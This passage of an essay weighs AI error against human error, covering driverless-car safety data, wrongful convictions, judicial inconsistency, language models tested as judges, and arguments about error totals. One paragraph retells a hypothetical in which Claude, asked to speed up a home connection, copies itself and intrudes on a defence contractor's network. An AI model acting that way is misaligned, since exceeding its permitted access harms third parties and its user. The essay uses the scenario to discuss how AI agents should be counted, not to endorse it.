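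Mileage isn't the only evidence of safety. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a mailing list on system safety, a researcher who had reworked the problem with colleagues objected that Kalra and Paddock ignore everything about the car except its mileage. The researcher argued that nobody would develop such a car without precautions that give some confidence beforehand, and that safe driving then adds to that confidence. The researcher still thought strong claims would be hard to prove, because the final confidence depends heavily on the initial confidence.

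### Faults that a whole fleet shares

The formula treats each mile as a separate trial with the same risk. Cars that run the same software violate that assumption because they share its faults. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards at an odd angle, and both cars wrongly predicted where it would go. Waymo recalled the software two months later. It announced another recall in December 2025, after its cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses.

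On November 11, 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones, and the department found "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. One car had also tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic, according to Campbell's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026).

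The order applied only to California, but Waymo stopped freeway rides everywhere it offered them. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the affected areas as the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Freeway rides in California had already stopped once that year, also over safety problems.

Human drivers also stray into roadworks, but other drivers aren't taken off the road as a result. Waymo had good reason to take all its cars off the road, since a car in Phoenix would probably make the same mistake as one near San Francisco. Waymo can also repair every car at once, but nobody can retrain every human driver as quickly.

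The 82% figure includes none of this because the comparison excludes freeways. Even on city streets, an average over past miles is of little use for predicting a fault in a future software version.

### Which human is the yardstick

Waymo compares its cars with all the human drivers in the area, including the drunk, the exhausted and those looking at their phones. That is the right comparison for predicting how road safety will change if the cars replace a typical mix of drivers. It is less useful to a sober, attentive person deciding whether to drive home or take a driverless taxi.

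Sober drivers may be much safer than the average driver. Kalra and Paddock cite figures in which alcohol was involved in 41% of fatal American crashes. If drunk drivers cover only a small share of the miles, everyone else's death rate would be about 0.64 per 100 million miles, compared with 1.09 for all drivers. This probably overstates the difference, because alcohol can be involved in a crash without causing it. But with 0.64 as the benchmark, a machine would have to drive about 466 million miles without a death to show that it is as safe, rather than 275 million.

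Waymo uses an attentive, unimpaired driver as a benchmark in some of its other research. It can't calculate a real crash rate for such a driver, because nobody knows how many miles people drive while attentive and unimpaired.

For injury crashes on city streets, the choice of human baseline probably makes little difference. A careful driver would have to crash less than a fifth as often as the average driver to match Waymo's record. Newer cars don't explain that record. A study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, covering 25 million miles, found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving recent models. The choice of baseline would matter much more for a machine that was 10% safer than the average driver, because it could easily be more dangerous than a sober one.

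In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to draw up safety principles aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". British courts already judge motorists by much the same standard, so on paper the Act requires no more of machines than of people, but many people fall short of the standard and keep driving. It is also hard to apply as a statistical test, because crash records don't separate careful and competent drivers from the rest.

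A regulator could instead compare each new machine with the safest one already on the road. If one company's taxis had 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers and a rival's had 20% fewer, the rival's would be safer than the average driver but would still have more than four times the first company's injury crash rate. American regulators would struggle to make this comparison while Waymo is the only company that discloses its mileage.

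The public seems to want self-driving cars to be much safer than human drivers. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk. Some answered about self-driving cars and others about cars with human drivers. Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe for the same share of people to accept the risk. Half of the respondents hoped for a risk about a hundred times lower than today's. Waymo's rate of injury crashes is between five and six times lower than the human rate, which would meet the first standard but fall far short of the second.

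This is a double standard, but part of it may be reasonable. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, trace the high demands partly to people's belief that they drive better than average. Most people can in fact be safer than average, because a minority of drunk and reckless drivers raises the average crash rate. For those safer drivers, a car that only matched the average would be less safe than their own driving. By the alcohol figures above, that would justify asking for a car up to 1.7 times as safe as the average driver, but not one five or a hundred times as safe.

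### The cost of waiting

Strict safety requirements lead to more deaths if people keep dying in ordinary crashes while developers improve the machines. In 2017, RAND researchers Nidhi Kalra and David Groves modelled this effect by comparing a policy that allows driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average American driver with policies that wait until they are 75% or 90% safer. The early policy could prevent thousands of deaths over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. Over the long term, it saved more lives under every combination of conditions they tried.

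Driverless cars could be safer than human drivers and still be involved in thousands of deaths a year. If they did all of America's driving and the death rate fell by 10%, about 3,700 fewer people would die each year, but about 33,000 would still die in crashes. An 82% reduction, which nobody has shown for deaths, would leave about 6,600 deaths a year, or 18 a day. Anyone who judges driverless cars by total deaths alone would have to call that unacceptable, even though human drivers now account for about 100 deaths a day.

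Kalra's two studies are hard to combine, however. A regulator who wanted to admit cars that were 10% safer than human drivers would need evidence that they were safer, but even 8.8 billion miles of driving would be enough to estimate their death rate only to within 20%. The regulator could rely on injury crashes instead, as Waymo and IIHS do, or allow the cars and learn from their record whether they are safer.

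The benefit also depends on the public and regulators tolerating the cars after the first deaths. California took Waymo off its freeways for driving into construction zones, when the company's injury crash rate on city streets was 82% below that of human drivers. The maker of a car only 10% safer than human drivers would have a much weaker safety record to cite after a fatal fault.

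## How often courts get it wrong

Judicial error is harder to measure than medical error or bad driving. A crash is obvious when it happens, and a missed stroke usually becomes obvious later, while a wrongful conviction looks just like a correct one in the court's records. The defendant may insist on being innocent, but so do many guilty people, and the trial that was meant to settle the matter is over.

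When a wrongful conviction does come to light, it can take decades. Sandra Hemme was 20 when she falsely confessed to a murder in Missouri in 1980. She had served more than 43 years in prison when her case was dismissed in December 2024, according to the National Registry of Exonerations' *2024 Annual Report* (2025).

Courts also make the opposite error and acquit guilty people. Nobody keeps a register of wrongful acquittals, and because American prosecutors generally can't retry someone after an acquittal, few people have a reason to look for them. Criminal courts deliberately accept many of these errors, because requiring more proof reduces the number of innocent people convicted but increases the number of guilty people acquitted. A jury that acquits a guilty person because the evidence is thin has followed the law, even though the result is wrong.

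### Innocent people on death row

The best estimate of wrongful convictions covers death sentences, because lawyers and courts examine those cases far more closely than any others. *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death* (Gross, O'Brien and colleagues, 2014) estimates that at least 4.1% of people sentenced to death in the United States are innocent.

American courts sentenced 7,482 people to death between 1973 and 2004. By the end of 2004, the authorities had exonerated 117 of them, or 1.6%. The share who were innocent is probably higher, partly because exoneration takes years and many of the prisoners had been sentenced recently. More than a third had also been moved from death row to an ordinary prison sentence, usually life, and most of the effort to prove a prisoner's innocence stops once they no longer face execution.

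To correct for this, the researchers used survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients leave a study early. It calculates the chance of exoneration in each period only among people who are still on death row at the start of it, and then combines the periods. Suppose that courts sentence 1,000 people to death and exonerate 10 of them, or 1%, in the first decade. At the end of that decade 490 others move to life sentences, which leaves 500. Courts exonerate 10 of those, or 2%, in the second decade. The raw share is 20 in 1,000, or 2%, but the chance of exoneration for someone who stays for both decades is higher:

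1 − (0.99 × 0.98) ≈ 3%

With the real data, the estimate was 4.1% after about 21 years, with a confidence interval from 2.8% to 5.2%. If that rate applied to all 7,482 people, about 307 of them would be innocent, some 190 more than the authorities had exonerated.

The method assumes that prisoners who left death row were as likely to be innocent as those who stayed. Gross and colleagues think those who left were more likely to be innocent, because judges and governors are more willing to spare someone whose guilt they doubt. The method also misses innocent people who would never prove their innocence. Both problems would make 4.1% too low, which is why the researchers say "at least". A few of the exonerated may have been guilty, which would inflate the figure.

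The error rate for death sentences can't be applied to other convictions. Nearly all death sentences are for murder, and police under pressure to solve a murder may rely on a doubtful witness or confession, whereas they would drop a burglary case with evidence that weak. That suggests a lower rate for ordinary felonies. But most felony convictions follow a guilty plea. An innocent person may plead guilty to a minor charge to get out of jail sooner, and hardly anyone reviews those cases.

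Justice Antonin Scalia cited a much lower figure, 0.027%, in a 2006 Supreme Court opinion. He was quoting an article that had multiplied the known exonerations by about ten, to be generous, and divided the resulting 4,000 by 15 million felony convictions. The result is a guess because the multiplier was a guess. Which figure people believe may affect policy. *Examining the differential effects of information about the death penalty*, a study of Japanese public opinion, cites earlier research in which people's views of the death penalty changed at a false-conviction rate somewhere between 1% and 4.1%.

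### What the exoneration count leaves out

In November 2025, the National Registry of Exonerations (2025) documented its 3,750th American exoneration since 1989. The 147 people exonerated in 2024 had lost an average of 13.5 years to wrongful imprisonment. Barbara O'Brien, who worked on the death-row estimate and has edited the Registry, said that most false convictions are never corrected and so are not counted (Vick, *Wrongfully incarcerated Americans have served at least 25,000 years in prison*).

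The number of known wrongful convictions depends heavily on where people look. Murder accounts for 39% of the Registry's exonerations but only around 1% of felony convictions. *Characteristics of exonerated cases of child sexual abuse* explains that appeals rarely help because they mostly concern procedural errors. In Europe, where systematic counting began much later, *European exonerations* describes only 144 wrongful convictions recorded by May 2026. The low count is surely due more to limited searching than to the accuracy of European courts.

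Errors in minor cases sometimes come to light by accident. In Harris County, Texas, scores of people pleaded guilty to drug possession before the laboratory had tested what they were carrying, and the tests later found no illegal drugs. Nearly 200 defendants in the county cleared their names over four years. The mistaken drug convictions were discovered only because the laboratory still ran the tests after the guilty pleas, when it could easily have skipped them.

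Exoneration isn't perfect proof of innocence either. *Confessions and Denials When Guilty and Innocent* points out that in some of the Registry's cases, no outside evidence, such as DNA, clearly shows whether the person committed the crime.

Nobody knows how many wrongful convictions there are in a year, but an illustration gives a sense of the scale. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics estimated that state courts convicted about 1.1 million adults of felonies in 2006. Suppose that the figure is now one million and that 1% of those people are innocent:

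1,000,000 felony convictions × 1% = 10,000 innocent people convicted a year

A 1% error rate would mean about 27 wrongful convictions a day, or 68 for every exoneration in 2024. The 1% is invented, like the chatbot's rate of one harmful reply in a million. A rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 wrongful convictions a year.

Even an accurate total would be an awkward baseline for a machine judge. The Registry found official misconduct in 71% of the 2024 exonerations, and in 95 of the 147 cases the authorities had failed to disclose evidence that favoured the defendant. A jury that never sees such evidence may reason perfectly well and still convict an innocent person, and a machine with the same file would probably do the same. (Official misconduct didn't appear in any of the 15 Dutch exonerations in *Comparative perspectives on wrongful convictions*, so the American share may not apply elsewhere.)

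### Judges who disagree

Disagreement can reveal errors even when nobody can find out the right answer. If two judges reach opposite decisions on a case that has one right answer, one of them is wrong.

Asylum cases come close to a natural experiment, because a clerk assigns them at random to an immigration court's judges. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) analysed about 140,000 decisions by 225 immigration judges. In the Miami court, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%.

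If those two judges had similar cases, they would have disagreed on at least 83 out of every 100. At least one of them would be wrong each time, so their error rates must add up to at least 83%, an average of at least 41.5% each. These two were extremes, so the figure doesn't describe a typical judge. Asylum law leaves some room for judgment about whether an applicant has shown a well-founded fear of persecution, but surely not enough to explain a gap of 83 points. Similar grant rates wouldn't prove that judges agree, because two judges could each grant 40% of claims but choose different applicants.

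*Refugee Roulette* found that the outcome also depended strongly on the judge's gender and previous career, and on whether the applicant had a lawyer. The effect of lawyers is harder to interpret, because lawyers may prefer applicants with strong claims.

The disparities aren't limited to Miami. TRAC's *Massive Immigration Court asylum disparities persist, regardless of court location or nationality* (2007) analyzed all asylum decisions from fiscal years 2001 to 2006 and concluded that the judge's identity often matters more than the facts of the case. In 2016 the US Government Accountability Office published an analysis of later decisions, up to 2014. After adjusting for differences between applicants, it found that a typical applicant fighting deportation still had a chance of asylum that varied by 57 percentage points depending on the judge.

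Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein give a vocabulary for such errors in their book *Noise* (2021). Bias is error that leans in one direction on average. Noise is unwanted variation between judgments that ought to be the same. Suppose that three judges sentence the same offender to three, five and seven years, and that the right sentence is six. Their average is five, so they have a bias of one year towards leniency, and the spread around five is noise. The two combine in a simple way:

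average squared error = bias² + noise²

The judges miss by three years, one year and one year, so the average squared error is (9 + 1 + 1) ÷ 3, or about 3.7. Bias accounts for 1 of that and noise for about 2.7. Calculating the bias requires knowing that six years is the correct sentence, but anyone can calculate the noise from the three sentences alone.

A single judge can also be inconsistent from hour to hour, though the most famous evidence for this is disputed. A 2011 study found that the share of favourable parole rulings fell steadily during a session and recovered after meal breaks. As *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) notes, a reply in the same journal attributed much of the pattern to the order of the cases, which wasn't random.

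### Predicting who will come back to court

Bail is one of the few judicial decisions whose outcome anyone can check. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant should wait for trial in jail or at home. New York law required judges to consider only whether the defendant would return to court, which is the kind of prediction statistical models are designed to make.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used records of about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained a model to predict who would fail to appear in court, based on age, current charge and criminal record, but not race. They then simulated letting the model choose whom to jail. With the same number of people in jail, failures to appear, which they call crime, would have fallen by up to 24.7%. Alternatively, the city could have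 jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in failures to appear.

The judges' mistakes were often large. They released almost half of the defendants the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released failed to return to court.

However, the researchers could observe whether defendants came back to court only if judges had released them. The simulation assumed that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records, but a judge may have jailed them for a reason missing from the data, such as something they said in the courtroom. In that case the model would underestimate the risk of releasing them.

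The researchers addressed this by comparing lenient judges with strict ones. Suppose that a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. If the two get similar cases, the researchers can start with the lenient judge's 90 and jail, on paper, the 10 whom the model rates riskiest. The lenient judge released all of the remaining 80, so their outcomes are on record. The researchers could then compare these 80 with the strict judge's 80 without guessing what anyone would have done. The model did better in this test too. The test can't show what would happen if the model released people whom even lenient judges jail, and the largest reductions in jailing depend partly on such releases.

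The study is good evidence that a machine can make this prediction better than judges, but the benefit in practice depends on whether judges follow the machine. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on risk assessment in criminal justice, finds that such tools have had modest or no effect on pretrial and sentencing decisions. The clinicians in Kenya also left much of their AI tool's advice unused.

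### Language models given the same cases

Most legal questions have no outcome to predict, so researchers compare language models directly with judges. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that other researchers had already given to 31 US federal judges. The experiment varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions but sympathy didn't, while the judges showed the opposite pattern. Law students had behaved much like GPT-4o. Changing the instructions didn't make the model decide like a judge.

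Posner described another experiment in an April 2026 lecture, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones*. Human judges and AI models had to decide which jurisdiction's law should apply to a dispute, a question that rules can settle. The judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the models applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes.

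Sentencing has no agreed correct answer against which to measure error. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases of rape and violence. The models' sentences varied less than the judges' and were, on average, closer to the judges' mean. The study uses that mean as a minimal benchmark and suggests that the models can be more accurate than judges.

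Being closer to the judges' mean sentence shows that a model is more accurate than the judges only if that mean is roughly right. Suppose three judges choose sentences of four, six and eight years, and a model always chooses five. The model is one year from the judges' mean, and the judges are 1.3 years from it on average. But if the right sentence is eight years, the model is wrong by three years every time and the judges by only two on average, because the model has no noise but a larger bias.

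*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner* (2026) found a similar problem when models graded answers about European human rights cases. Three models agreed with each other much more than three human graders did, but their scores matched the human average only weakly. But the human graders agreed so little that their average may not be a good standard either.

Different models can disagree even when each is consistent. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* tested whether models would recommend breaking a contract for a better deal and compensating the other side. GPT-5 recommended it every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9% of the time. That gap is wider than the one between the two Miami judges, although the models were giving advice, not ruling on a case. However, *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) found that people's views of what is reasonable varied far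 more than models' did, and *Generative Gap Filling* also found that models agreed with each other more than people did. Choi (2026) found that models' legal interpretations also change with the wording of the prompt.

A skilled lawyer might exploit this flexibility. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) gave 20 model set-ups the same facts and opposing arguments from two advocates. The quality of the arguments could sway every major model, according to Scottish Legal News' *Study: AI judges risk being too persuadable*. Judges should respond to good arguments, but the danger is that the side with the better lawyer wins a case it should have lost, which also happens with human judges.

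Some tests have right answers, such as the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), models took that exam and got 72% of the facts right but less than 40% of the legal reasoning. Those models are now out of date. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job* (2026) tested newer ones by planting an error in a lawyer's submission while also giving the model judge the correct record. The error reached 2.9% of 3,832 rulings. That low rate may overstate how carefully the models checked, since they might have remembered the real cases. They pointed out and corrected the error in only 9% of rulings, or 25% when the instructions said this was their duty.

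### When following the law is poor judgment

The war crimes experiment is difficult to score because the law and good judgment can require different decisions. If the right decision is the one that precedent supports, GPT-4o did better than the federal judges. Posner isn't sure this is the right test. He asked his audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?" because law students, like GPT-4o, are formalists.

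A rule has to cover cases its drafters didn't foresee. Suppose an appeal must arrive within 30 days, with no exceptions, and someone files on day 31 after a week in intensive care. A judge who applies the rule strictly will reject the appeal. Another judge might find a way to hear it, and many people would think that the better decision. But a judge who can bend the rule for a patient can also bend it for someone who is merely likeable. The experiment can't show whether the judges' sympathy was wisdom or favouritism.

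In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Katz and Zamir studied the conflict between following a legal rule and doing justice in the case. Their six experiments covered about 50,000 decisions by three language models, laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. The people balanced the two aims, but the models mostly did not. When told to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice, and when told to decide by justice, they disregarded the rules. Asking them to consider sympathy for the parties, or to predict what a judge would do, made them only somewhat less rigid.

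The models in the study were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Newer models have since replaced them and may be less rigid. A model that balanced law and justice as people do would still be hard to score, because someone would first have to decide how much weight justice should get, and judges disagree about that.

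## Does the argument condemn humanity as well?

Defenders of AI often complain that people count errors only against machines. "We forgive human error as if it were weather," the technology writer Om Malik wrote in April 2026. The Observer's *Biased machines may be easier to fix than biased humans* describes AI researchers who are annoyed that any death caused by a driverless car provokes an outcry, while ordinary crashes kill nearly 40,000 people a year in the United States.

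The parity reply turns this complaint into an argument:

1. If a large total of serious errors is enough to make a decision-maker unacceptable, that holds for every decision-maker, human or not.
2. Humanity's total is large.
3. People should not stop making decisions because of it.
4. So a large total is not enough to make a decision-maker unacceptable.

If a large total number of errors were enough to make a decision-maker unacceptable, people would have to stop making decisions. Hardly anyone believes that they should, so an unacceptable decision-maker must have some other fault. An AI could still be unacceptable because its error rate is high, and the argument doesn't show that AI is as good as people at any task.

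The argument also works only if two of its terms keep the same meaning throughout, and a critic can object to either. "Decision-maker" has to cover both a chatbot and the whole of humanity, and "unacceptable" has to mean "should stop making decisions", not just "should do better".

### What counts as one decision-maker

A critic could apply the rule only to single agents. Humanity isn't one, because it is eight billion people who make their own decisions, and each of them makes only a tiny share of the errors. If one doctor seriously harmed 2,200 patients a day, the hospital would stop that doctor immediately, and the critic can say that a chatbot with a similar total should be stopped too.

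But a real doctor sees perhaps 25 patients a day. We would stop a doctor who harmed 2,200 people because that seems to require an extremely high error rate, or malice. If the doctor could treat hundreds of millions of patients a day and harmed a smaller share of them than any colleague did, stopping the doctor would lead to more injuries, provided that the colleagues could treat all those patients.

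It is also unclear whether a chatbot is a single agent. The table uses the invented rate of one harmful reply in a million and ChatGPT's mid-2025 traffic, with a hypothetical equal split of that traffic among five models.

| What counts as one decision-maker | Messages a day | Expected harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| One user's chatbot | 3.6 | One in about 760 years |
| One of the five models | 500 million | 500 a day |
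| The company | 2.5 billion | 2,500 a day |

A limit of ten harmful replies a day would rule out the company and all five models but allow every user's chatbot, although the same people are harmed in each case. The company could meet the limit by splitting into 250 firms that each gave ten harmful replies a day. Splitting would protect nobody, so a fixed limit on each decision-maker's total can't be the right rule.

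Philosophers and lawyers don't agree on the right unit either. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that a user talks to a virtual entity tied to one conversation's memory, not to the model or the hardware. *The Artificial Self* identifies several coherent ways to draw the boundary, including around the running copy, the model or the persona.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a home user who lets Claude speed up a slow internet connection. Claude makes seventeen copies of itself and works with models from other companies, and three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. The story could be counted as having one Claude or eighteen. They would count any collection of AIs that pursues a coherent set of goals as one agent, because a legal penalty can deter only something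 that acts on goals. By that standard, one agent could include several companies' models, and two copies of the same model could be different agents.

The public may draw the boundary even more widely. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, 2024) reports that people judge AIs in general for one AI's wrongdoing more harshly than they judge people in general for one person's. If all AIs count as one agent, its total is the largest of all, but then it is hard to see why all people shouldn't count as one agent too.

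A better reason to add up a machine's decisions is that somebody controls them all. Thoma's *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* describes a self-driving car approaching a stumbling pedestrian. If the car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing the pedestrian. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car. Changing lanes leads to fewer expected deaths, 0.002 instead of 0.003, but a driver who faces this choice once in a lifetime might reasonably stay in lane to rule out killing two people.

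A designer has to make one choice for every car. Over 100,000 such moments, staying in lane would kill about 300 people and changing lanes about 200. If the outcomes are independent, there is only about a 0.7% chance that changing lanes would kill more than 250. It would be unreasonable for the designer to choose about 100 more deaths for the sake of a caution that made sense for one driver. Nobody was in this position when people did all the driving. Regulators could influence drivers, but drivers have little time to think in an emergency and wouldn't let the state dictate every move.

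So the total matters to a designer as a way to compare options. Two hundred deaths is a lot, but a limit of 100 would forbid both manoeuvres, and the car has to do one of them. The option with the smallest total also has the lowest expected harm per decision. A designer who controls many decisions therefore has a reason to choose the safest option available, but no reason to reject it because the total is still large.

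### Why 2,500 and 2,200 are not comparable

The hypothetical chatbot gives 2,500 harmful replies a day, and 2,200 Americans a day are seriously harmed after a misdiagnosis. These numbers are close only by coincidence, because the chatbot's figure depends on an invented rate.

Even if someone measured the chatbot's rate, its total would count harmful replies, while the misdiagnosis total counts people. One person who follows bad advice for a week may receive a dozen harmful replies. The chatbot's total also covers users all over the world, while the patients are all in the United States. Americans sent about 330 million of the 2.5 billion daily messages, so their share would be about 330 harmful replies a day. Finally, the misdiagnosis total includes patients who would have died anyway, while the chatbot's total is defined to include only replies that did harm.

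The largest mismatch is in the number of chances to do harm. The misdiagnosis estimate starts from cases of dangerous disease, 4.4% of which end in serious harm after an error, while most chatbot messages involve no such danger. If one message in a thousand did, a chatbot that does serious harm once in a million messages would do it in one in a thousand of the dangerous ones, which is still far below 4.4%. An average would also hide any users who deliberately seek out failures, and any rare disaster that accounted for most of the harm.

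Even so, misdiagnosis and road deaths are enough to establish that humanity's total is large. People who give the parity reply often make the stronger claim that humans would make at least as many errors as AI at the same volume. The evidence supports this for injury crashes on the city streets where Waymo operates, but nobody has the data to test it for chatbots.

### Living with errors without accepting them

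We can let people go on making decisions without approving of their errors. *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, distinguishes between tolerating a risk and accepting it. An acceptable risk is one that people are prepared to take "pretty well as it is". People tolerate a risk when they live with it for the sake of some benefit, trust that someone is controlling it, and want it reduced further where possible. Traffic killed more than 5,000 people a year in Britain at the time, and people still drove, though the danger made them cautious.

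Sweden has put the distinction into policy. In October 1997 its parliament passed a road safety bill whose long-term goal is that nobody should be killed or seriously injured in traffic. *Vision Zero* (2017) gives the bill's underlying principle, that such deaths and injuries "can never be ethically acceptable". Swedes kept driving, but Trafikverket's *Vision Zero*, a page from the Swedish Transport Administration, explains that the policy moved the ultimate responsibility for safety from road users to the people who design the system, including road authorities and vehicle makers. Trafikverket's *This is Vision Zero* adds that roads and vehicles must suit people's capabilities. Drivers will sometimes misjudge a junction, so engineers might build a roundabout there, where the same mistake is more likely to damage a car than to kill someone.

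If "unacceptable" means "should do better", then, the volume argument does condemn humanity, and rightly. A large human total is a reason for reform.

The philosopher Evan Williams (2015) reaches a much harsher verdict in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, arguing that Western societies are probably committing some terrible wrong without knowing it. By a moral catastrophe he means serious, large-scale wrongdoing that involves many members of society, as slavery did. Nearly every past society had moral blind spots of this kind while thinking well of itself, and he doubts that ours is an exception.

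His other argument is mathematical. Suppose that we are 95% confident that legal abortion is not a moral catastrophe, 95% confident that the high rate of imprisonment isn't one either, and so on for 15 independent issues. The chance that we are right about all of them is

0.95¹⁵ ≈ 46%

so it is more likely than not that we are catastrophically wrong about at least one.

The 95% and the 15 are illustrative, and the result depends on how the possible mistakes are related. If the 15 judgments were either all right or all wrong, the chance of any catastrophe would be 5%. If no two of the mistakes could occur together, it would be 75%. Williams points out that some of them exclude each other, such as punishing criminals too harshly and punishing them too leniently. He also thinks a full list would be much longer than 15. He acknowledges that someone who denies that there are moral facts can reject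 the whole argument.

These catastrophes are mostly different from the errors in medical and court records. Williams estimates that at least 1.5 million American prisoners would be free if the United States imprisoned people at the rate of Britain, Canada or Mexico. Even if their imprisonment is unjust, a court that applied the law perfectly would still have sent them to prison, so no count of judicial errors would include them. A careful doctor can also miss a stroke without doing anything wrong. The 795,000 harms a year from misdiagnosis are on the scale Williams has in mind, about a million victims a year, but they would count as wrongdoing only to the extent that society could reasonably have prevented them.

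Even so, Williams thinks people should keep making decisions. He considers a society that does as little as possible, or even lets itself die out, to avoid doing wrong. Such a society would fail everyone it could have helped, and its children would be as ignorant as their parents. He recommends faster intellectual progress, so that people discover their mistakes sooner, and laws and institutions that are easy to change. His example of what to avoid is the Corwin Amendment, which Congress passed in 1861 but the states never ratified. It would have permanently barred the federal government from abolishing slavery.

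Humanity has nobody to hand its decisions to, except perhaps AI itself, but society can realistically refuse to use an AI and leave the decisions to people. Refusing does harm wherever the AI is safer, as with the lives lost while society waits for developers to perfect driverless cars. Because people would have to make the same number of decisions as the AI, the better choice is whichever has the lower rate of harm.

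### Decisions that nobody would otherwise have made

AI makes the same number of decisions as people did only if it replaces human decisions without adding new ones. If it also adds new ones, the total number of errors can rise while the error rate falls. Suppose people make a million decisions and get 2% wrong, which is 20,000 errors. An AI takes over all of them and gets 1% wrong, which cuts the errors to 10,000. But because the AI is cheap and convenient, people also use it for two million decisions that nobody would otherwise have made. At the same error rate, these add 20,000 errors, bringing the total to 30,000, or 50% more than before.

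AI health advice can add to a professional's judgment or replace it. More than half of Americans who recently used AI for health questions did so before or after seeing a doctor, according to West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026). For them the AI mostly added advice, but 14% of recent users told Gallup that AI advice had led them to skip a visit to a healthcare provider in the past 30 days.

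Many others might not have seen anyone. PBS reports that in the same research, about four in ten users wanted help outside business hours and about three in ten didn't want to pay for a visit. Outside medicine, too, people use AI for things that would otherwise go undone. In Anthropic's survey of its own engineers and researchers, 27% of the work they did with the help of its model Claude consisted of tasks that nobody would otherwise have done.

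The parity reply is weaker when an AI makes decisions that no person would otherwise have made, because there is no human error to offset against the AI's. The Health and Safety Executive observed that people want the risks others impose on them to be far lower than the risks they choose. Someone hurt by such a decision, which they never asked for, has a strong complaint even if the AI rarely errs.

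But going without a decision can also cause harm. A parent who can't reach a doctor at two in the morning still has to do something about a feverish child, and may do the wrong thing. To judge an added decision fairly, we have to compare it with what would have happened without it. In the example above, the two million new decisions include 1.98 million correct ones. Whether they were worth 20,000 errors depends on what the correct ones achieved and how bad the errors were.

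### Checks designed for human mistakes

An error does less harm if someone catches it, and most methods of catching errors developed around the mistakes people make. Schneier and Sanders (2025) give examples in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*. Hospital staff mark the correct limb before surgery and count the instruments afterwards. Casinos rotate their dealers because people make more mistakes after doing the same task for a long time. Bookkeepers enter each transaction twice, and appeal courts review trials.

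These checks work because human mistakes are fairly predictable. People tend to err at the edge of their knowledge and when they are tired. Someone who makes one mistake in calculus usually makes others, and people who are bad at calculus will often admit it. Schneier and Sanders argue that language models' mistakes differ from human ones in their "weirdness" rather than their frequency or severity. A model may answer hard questions correctly, then get an easy one absurdly wrong with complete confidence. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, took a similar view in May 2025, when he suspected that models made things up less often than people do but "in more surprising ways", according to Madhyamam.

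A system with a lower error rate can therefore do more harm. Suppose doctors get 2% of decisions wrong and an AI gets 1% wrong. If a second reader catches nine in ten of the doctors' errors, because they are the kind doctors make, 0.2% of decisions remain wrong. If the same reader catches only half of the AI's errors, 0.5% remain wrong, which is two and a half times the rate for doctors.

The catch rates are invented, but the concern is realistic. Clinicians at the Kenyan clinics that tested an AI assistant did not reliably tell its good advice from its bad. Often, nobody else checks the advice. Medical Economics (2026) reports that 42% of adults who used AI for physical health advice, and 58% of those who used it for mental health advice, didn't follow up with a clinician.

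The contrast between human and machine mistakes is probably less sharp than this suggests. Schneier and Sanders themselves note that small changes in wording can change a model's answer, but survey researchers find the same effect in people. They were also describing the models of early 2025, and later models may fail differently. Some checks work better on machines. A user can ask a model the same question twenty times in slightly different words and compare the answers, while few human experts would agree to this.

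Developers can also test a model and correct it before anyone relies on it. Medical schools test their students too, but nobody can quickly correct every doctor's judgment. Volume makes such corrections more valuable. Halving the chatbot's hypothetical rate would prevent 1,250 serious harms a day, while halving the same rate for a human adviser who answers 25 questions a day would prevent about one every 220 years. A repair costing millions could therefore easily be worth it for the chatbot, though it would be absurd for the adviser.

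A developer with billions of users should spend far more on preventing errors than any one person should. A company that failed to make a cheap fix would be at fault even if its model already did better than people. But this doesn't mean the model must be far better than people before anyone may use it.

### When volume counts in favour of AI

The multiplication that makes a small failure rate look alarming also makes a small advantage large:

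errors avoided = number of decisions × (human error rate − AI error rate)

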